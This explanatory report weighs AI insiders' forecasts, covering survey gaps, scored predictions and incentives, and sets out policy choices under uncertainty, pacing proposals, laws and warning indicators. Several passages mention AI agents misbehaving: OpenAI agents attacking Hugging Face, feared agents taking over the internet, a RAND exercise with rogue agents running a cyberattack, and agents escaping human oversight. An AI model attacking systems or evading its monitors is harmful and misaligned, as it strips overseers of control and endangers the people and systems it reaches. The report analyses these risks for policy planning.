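In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. Korinek and colleagues used the American adults' answers in their economic model. The first three rows below come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), and the last two come from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

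| Question | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| With AI, does a task take a quarter of the time or less? (people who use AI at work) | 26% yes | 59% yes |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? (people with jobs) | 5% yes | Over half yes |
| What share of your working hours could AI cover by 2030? (people with jobs) | 28% on average | 75% on average |
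| Growth in American GDP in 2030 that the answers imply | 5.4% (median) | 17.1% (median) |

The median staff answer implies faster growth than the 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which some outside reviewers considered more of a thought experiment.

The two groups agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think people at Anthropic differ from the other group in their experience of AI, not in their theory of the labour market.

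Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in implied growth. That is a reason for caution, because METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time saved. Anthropic's staff use much better models than the developers in that trial did, so their savings may be real, but a survey can't show this. Part of the gap about people's own jobs may come from differences between the jobs rather than disagreement, since a programmer at Anthropic who says 75% and a roofer who says 5% could both be right.

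The survey also can't show whether working at Anthropic changes people's expectations or whether Anthropic attracts people who already expect a lot from AI. To find out, a researcher could question recruits on their first day and again a year later, and ask the same questions of people who turned down a job there. If recruits already give a 90% chance of a Nobel-level discovery on their first day, the high figure among staff is weak evidence about what they have seen inside the company.

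AI experts are sometimes less pessimistic than the public about jobs. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared about 1,000 American AI experts, whom it found through conferences, with more than 5,000 adults. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. A journalist who writes that "experts expect mass unemployment" should therefore say which experts.

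### What insiders know better

When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, its research group on the effects of AI, it said the institute had information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". AI companies do have private information about their unreleased models and spending plans. OpenAI's staff knew before anyone outside the company that a model could solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A company also knows how many chips it has ordered and how much it will spend on its next training run. This information helps insiders predict what AI will be able to do over the next year or so.

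Insiders also see early what happens when a workplace uses AI for almost everything. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, but even those in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, adds that 80% of delays in Claude sessions happened because an agent was waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Other firms that use AI this heavily can expect the same shortage of human attention.

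Conclusions about jobs are harder to draw from a company like Anthropic. It has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, but a smaller share can still mean more people. Suppose a growing company hires 100 technical staff one year, including 20 juniors, and 300 the next, including 45 juniors. The junior share falls from 20% to 15%, but the number of juniors hired more than doubles. A company that isn't growing could cut the share by the same amount and hire fewer juniors.

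Insiders have no comparable advantage on labour markets, elections or war. Amodei writes that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out to be wrong. Labour economists could say the same about his theory of jobs. He knows which of his customers are adopting AI quickly, but not how fast wages will adjust, which in Anthropic's own model determines whether office workers mostly lose pay or jobs. He also admits he isn't sure whether nuclear weapons would deter a country with far better AI. That depends on submarines, satellites and how political leaders act under pressure, and a defence ministry knows more about these than he does.

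AI companies can hire people with expertise they lack, and Anthropic employs several well-known economists. These economists' forecasts deserve attention because they publish their assumptions, and the same forecasts would deserve as much attention if they came from a university. A company's private information is useful to outsiders only if the company releases it. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's work, readers commented that Anthropic should publish better data.

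### Five dated predictions

Most of what insiders say about the future has no deadline. These five predictions do:

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: in three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025: within one to five years, AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" | May 2030 | Open |
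| Altman, June 2025: 2026 will likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Correct |
| Hassabis, January 2025: he hopes for AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, January 2026: in six to twelve months, AI may do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | January 2027 | Not yet |

Amodei made the first prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and added that AI might write essentially all code within twelve months. He didn't say whose code he meant. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, which many people who repeated the 90% figure left out. In October 2025 he told a conference that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. But in May 2026 Anthropic said that AI wrote 80% of its merged code. Both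 figures could be right if Amodei's included short scripts that people use once and delete, but for software in general the prediction was clearly wrong. It was still a better guide to the next two years than the view that AI would only ever help with a few lines at a time.

The prediction about entry-level jobs is much harder to score. Axios, which first reported it, added that unemployment might rise to between 10% and 20%. Because Amodei said "could", no outcome can prove him wrong, and his range of one to five years runs until May 2030. In his January 2026 essay, he first writes that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, then describes his prediction as one about jobs being "disrupted". A junior lawyer who checks an AI's research instead of doing it herself has a disrupted job but is still employed.

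The evidence so far shows weaker hiring but no collapse. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies, which described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are all Anthropic customers, so they may be ahead of most employers in adopting AI. The result fits the 13% fall in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the occupations most exposed to AI. For Amodei to be right about half of these jobs, such a fall would have to become several times larger by 2030. His warning goes at least as far as the worst of three scenarios from Anthropic's economists, in which unemployment reaches 11.9% in 2030, near the bottom of the range that Axios reported.

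Altman was right that AI would produce new insights, since it solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, which is too vague to score because factory robots already do such tasks. He also made the failed forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Hassabis's prediction concerned Isomorphic Labs, a drug company he also leads. A year later he moved the target to the end of 2026. Amodei's latest prediction about software engineers has a month left to come true, but agents at OpenAI still needed help with more than half of the longer research tasks they completed in August.

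Five well-known predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, though they fit Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The one clear success was about what a model could do by itself, while the two misses also depended on other programmers' habits or on preparing a drug for human trials.

### Money, belief and fear

In 2023 Anthropic itself wrote that almost everyone who had said they were working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". An AI company has reasons to make that claim anyway. Investors pay more for shares in a company that may soon automate most office work, and talented researchers want to work on something historic. Rivalry adds pressure, because a company that seems to be falling behind may lose both investors and researchers. Employees who own shares also benefit from such claims, even if nobody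 asks them to exaggerate.

Belief can distort judgement even when money plays no part. People who doubt that AGI is possible rarely apply to build it, and those who join spend their days with others who expect it soon. Someone who fears AI but helps to build it also has a reason to think that AGI is coming regardless, because the job would otherwise be harder to justify. Fear can also make people stress the worst case. Amodei describes his essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake", and a writer with that aim will naturally spend more time on disasters than on ordinary outcomes.

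Other pressures make insiders say too little. A company that admits its models are dangerous risks lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers. Staff may also worry about embarrassing colleagues or losing their jobs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, explained why he was taking a job at Anthropic in 2025. To his credit, he disclosed that the communications staff of both organisations had seen the post before he published it. Readers rarely learn when this happens, or what a writer left out because of it.

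The clearest recent case of this pressure is at OpenAI. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying they had mishandled sensitive information.

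ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

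OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, since a description of how it monitors its agents might help someone evade the monitoring. The researchers have reputations to defend. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. If employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, their safest choice is to tell outside evaluators less, so silence from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

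Many people already distrust the companies. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026) reports on an Anthropic poll of 51,993 Americans, only 15% of whom trusted AI companies to police what they build. Such distrust is a good reason to want outside inspectors, but it doesn't show which of the companies' predictions are false.

### Is it all hype?

Some critics think predictions about AGI are mainly a way of selling it. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argued in *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (*The Atlantic*, October 2024) that much of Altman's job is to keep people thinking about a wonderful future so that they overlook today's disappointing products. Karpf wanted people to judge AI by what it does now.

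Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves developed a broader theory in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts for many years because it concerns something that doesn't exist yet and that nobody can define precisely, so no single failure disproves it. Company leaders and investors tell stories that make AGI seem desirable and urgent, and make democratic oversight seem too slow to be useful. The stories attract money, which makes AGI seem more likely and so attracts more money. On this view, warnings of catastrophe can serve the same purpose as promises, because only a very powerful product could destroy the world.

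Later events have weakened the part of this criticism about the technology. Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic huge sums for existing products. Someone who followed Karpf's advice in 2024 and judged AI only by what it could do at the time would have been unprepared for the proofs of 2026. The theory also doesn't easily explain people such as Kokotajlo, who expected to lose a fortune by speaking freely, or Altman's request for limits on his own company's research. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that limits may suit a company that is already ahead. But a theory that explains promises, warnings and calls for regulation equally well doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true.

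The criticism is still strong for predictions about society. A proof in mathematics doesn't make it more likely that governments will share the gains or that people will enjoy life without work. Karpf's advice is sound for a hospital manager deciding what to buy this year, but it is a bad guide for an official planning for 2032.

### Reading an insider's claim

1. What exactly did the person say, and by when? Look for the original wording, including any "could" or "if" that later reports dropped.
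2. Is the claim about what a model can do, how many people will use it, or how society will change? Insiders know most about the first.
3. Does it draw on something only the company can see, such as an unreleased model? If so, has the company published the evidence or let an outsider examine it?
4. Who else would have to act for it to come true?
5. What would the speaker gain if people believed it, and what might it cost them to say it?
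6. Do other insiders with similar information disagree, and about which step?
7. How did the speaker's earlier predictions of the same kind turn out?

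## Choosing what to do when forecasts cannot settle the matter

Reading insiders' claims carefully can rule out some forecasts, but officials have to pass budgets and laws before anyone knows which of the remaining ones is right. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people deciding can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how their actions would affect the outcome. The usual method is to choose the action with the best average result, but it doesn't work here because calculating an average result requires probabilities.

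### Finding measures that work in several futures

One alternative is to choose the policy whose worst mistake is smallest. The planner lists a few scenarios and estimates what each policy would cost in each of them. The "regret" of a policy is how much worse it does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. The costs below are invented:

| Policy | AI stalls | AI spreads gradually | AI improves explosively | Largest regret |
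|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 50 | 25 |
| Build expertise and prepare emergency measures | 1 | 3 | 30 | 5 |
| Impose strict limits now | 10 | 12 | 25 | 10 |

Doing nothing is best if AI stalls, and strict limits are best if it improves explosively. Building expertise is never more than 5 worse than the best choice, so a cautious planner would pick it. But if strict limits cut the loss from explosive improvement to 5 instead of 25, the largest regret (how much worse a choice is than the best one) would be 45 for doing nothing, 25 for building expertise and 10 for strict limits, so the same planner would pick strict limits. Two officials can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still want different policies, because they disagree about how well limits would work.

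Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments start with measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method nobody uses yet. These include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking what they can do and holding regular talks with other countries. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting, attended by two members of Congress, about similar "no regrets" measures. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and don't depend on a single milestone, so governments needn't settle the definition of AGI before acting. The label "no regrets" is slightly too generous, since a specialist who tests models for a ministry can't spend those hours on today's problems.

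### Matching the timing to the problem

A government also has to decide when to act, and Sarma and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the field. The timing of security measures should depend on what models can do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so testers need access before it goes on sale, and planners should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Measures to help workers can wait for visible effects, such as falling wages, but work on the systems that deliver the help has to start sooner, because better unemployment insurance may take years of legislation and administrative work. Support for research should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

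The RAND team suggests triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks without help. But they warn against letting a trigger change the plan automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement changed policy much. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can write into a rule in advance.

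A trigger can instead force a decision. For example, a law could require an agency to publish which of its prepared measures it will use, and why, within 30 days of independent testers confirming a dangerous ability. The agency could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain that choice. Even a trigger like this takes time to set up. If the insiders who expect AGI within one to four years are right, many slower preparations won't be ready in time, which is a reason to start with the quick ones.

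### How advice changed in RAND's exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as advisers to the US president during an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first heard that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a threshold it described as AGI and wanted government support.

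Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims itself, because both the Chinese deadline and the company's announcement could have been wrong.

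*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes four runs of another scenario, "Robot Insurgency", in which AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack and nobody is sure who is behind them. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if the agents were acting for themselves and had spread that widely. They therefore gave priority to preparing beforehand, with faster ways to analyse an attack, sturdier power and communications networks, and a detailed plan.

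Ten runs of invented crises can show which facts a government would want in a real one, though not which response would succeed. Most of these facts are easier to collect before a crisis. Another RAND paper, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), suggests a way to make the argument about first-mover advantage less urgent. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the Cold War, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to race or to strike first.

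### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would reduce the loss from a disaster from 50 to 25. If the chance of disaster is p, the precaution saves 25p on average. It is worth taking when 25p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 4%. All of these inputs are guesses, and the calculation helps show which guesses matter most.

A precaution that slows AI down also postpones its benefits. If the delay costs d, the precaution pays when p is above (1 + d) divided by the loss it prevents:

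| What the precaution does | No delay | Delay costs 1 | Delay costs 4 | Delay costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves a loss of 50 | 4% | 8% | 20% | 44% |
| Cuts a loss of 50 by a tenth | 20% | 40% | Never pays | Never pays |
| Halves a loss of 500 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2% | 4.4% |

These thresholds include the loss from delay whether or not a disaster would have happened. If the disaster would have destroyed the benefits anyway, delay causes a loss only when there would have been no disaster, and the 44% in the top row falls to 31%.

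A disagreement between forecasters affects a decision only when their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold for acting. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Based on those estimates, both groups would reject a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is at least 4%. If the threshold were 0.8%, only the experts would accept it.

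The calculation is easy to abuse, because someone who assumes a large enough loss can justify any precaution. Sarma and colleagues criticize the common argument that preparing too little is always worse than preparing too much on these grounds. They add that the harms of bad regulation are hard to see, since nobody can count the inventions never attempted. The best check is to ask how much of the loss the particular measure would prevent, because a measure that prevents none of it, such as a form that companies fill in and nobody reads, isn't justified however large the loss.

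Waiting can also be worthwhile, provided that someone prepares. Suppose a disaster would cost 25, the precaution costs 5 including delay, and the chance of disaster is either 1% or 39%, but nobody can yet tell which. The average chance is 20%, which makes the expected loss 5, so acting now gains nothing on average. If a government instead spends 0.5 on monitoring and on the ability to act later, and then acts only if the danger proves high, it gains about 1.9 on average. The spending is worthwhile as long as the warning arrives in time in more than about a fifth of the dangerous cases.

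### The proposals for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked for this kind of option in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The letter's central request was for help with an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the effort. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments that don't lay the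 groundwork early will either fail to cooperate or have to use much worse methods.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI development should start slowing down (Amodei, September 2026). AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

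His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with about as much access as an employee. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' support. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. In November he turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the outline. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block releases and even training runs that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a fixed procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

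The outline also includes a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts this period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it postponed training its next model from November to January.

A 90-day wait would delay each new model by less than 90 days, because the older model could keep helping. Suppose a new model takes 180 days to build with the latest AI's help, and work goes half as fast with the older AI. The company would do 45 days' worth of work during the wait and need another 135 days afterwards, so the model would take 225 days, or 25% longer. If AI had already shortened the process to 60 days, the same wait would stretch it to 105 days, or 75% longer. The rule would therefore matter most in an intelligence explosion, which Amodei wants it to prevent.

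### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want limits because they think even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond their understanding. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but less fair if an outside body can refuse a company permission to pass a limit.

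A limit also needs a unit of measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

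In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the later stage, in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still use that stage to make its models more capable. Perplexity could still be one of several measures if companies agreed on the test text and let outsiders run the test.

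### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its rules to suit itself. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use. A hypothetical $10 million audit would equal 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million.

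Lawmakers can largely meet this objection by exempting small companies. But safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Any exemption therefore trades some safety for more competition.

Sacks also doubts the companies' motives. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports his suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which helped set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". Even if he were right, the motive behind a proposal wouldn't show whether it would work. His practical argument is stronger. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried, and said that product liability, rather than a system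 of official approval, should discipline them.

Amodei answers that one company that refuses to slow down could put everyone at risk, and that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without the government's help. He wants liability as well as regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Liability works well for ordinary harm, such as a faulty medical product, but it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

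Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this suspicion but wants stronger government. He believes Amodei is sincere but says the proposals all benefit Anthropic. His most specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earn far less than its staff, and that they won't be independent if the company's backers pay them as much as its staff. Supervisors can work inside banks, he argues, because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November outline would make the evaluators compulsory, which meets part of this criticism. It would be stronger if a public levy on the industry funded their pay and if they had to wait several years before joining a company they had inspected.

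### The case for not slowing down

A slowdown could lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 3% may find that easy to believe, but anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that companies would waste the extra year, should oppose the delay.

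Slowing down could also help competitors that don't slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded companies in several countries to agree. If the United States leads China by about six months, as Kokotajlo estimates, a one-sided delay longer than that could give the lead away. Amodei therefore wants to combine slower progress at home with strict controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese use of foreign data centres and better protection against theft. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers impossible and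 undesirable.

Other objections are technical. Chips would keep accumulating during a delay, so a failed agreement could lead to a faster race, a danger that *AI 2040* tries to address. Strict rules could also deprive hospitals and network defenders of tools they need now. These objections are strongest against a long, general slowdown and weak against testing models before release or reporting incidents, which take little time.

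So far there has been more talk than slowing down. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new American federal laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, though Trump could veto it.

### What existing laws require

Some states and the EU have already passed laws that will give officials better information:

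| Law | What it requires or allows | Since or from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue; incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Law from 2027, audits from 2028 |
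| EU, AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | August 2026 |

The Paypers describes the New York and California rules in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Next Web details the EU's powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The EU's strict product-liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026.

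The state laws mainly produce information, while the EU's law also lets officials act on it. An incident report can trigger an investigation within days. But several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during companies' internal tests, and some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such tests. Illinois's first audits are also more than a year away, which is a long time if AI is improving as fast as METR's October assessment suggests.

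### Six indicators worth watching

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect measures and checking them often, because yearly reviews would be too slow if AI changed quickly. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes three that outsiders can't observe: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The following list includes the first two:

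| Indicator | What a change would favour | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises faster while staff and chips grow at their usual rate | *AI 2027*; a levelling off would favour "Plateau" | Models reach the top of a test, or learn to do well only on tests |
| AI does a growing share of AI research without help | *AI 2027* | The remaining tasks may be the ones that hold everything up |
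| People check a shrinking share of what agents do | Gradual disempowerment, or agents escaping control | A company may count checks by another AI as human oversight |
| AI is involved in a growing share of working hours | "Big AI"; slow growth would favour "AI as Normal Technology" | Hours of use don't show whether the work improved |
| Workers' share of national income falls, and displaced workers take longer to find jobs | Anthropic's extreme scenario | Interest rates or an ordinary recession can have the same effect |
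| The United States and China let each other inspect data centres | Plan A | Either country could hide a project from the inspectors |

Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the top row may become less useful when it matters most. The evidence for the second row is often secret, and even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted.

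The indicators are most useful when they diverge. If the first two rise sharply while AI's share of working hours barely changes, a government has reason to tighten security at AI companies but not yet to pay for mass retraining. If AI's share of working hours rises while capability levels off, helping workers becomes more urgent and emergency limits on AI training become less urgent.

Requiring two indicators to agree can also prevent false alarms. Suppose each of three indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70% chance of detecting a real change. If the government acts only when at least two of them give a warning, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3%, and the chance of detecting a real change rises to 78%. This works only if the indicators fail independently. Three figures from the same company wouldn't be independent, because one flawed set of records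 could distort them all.
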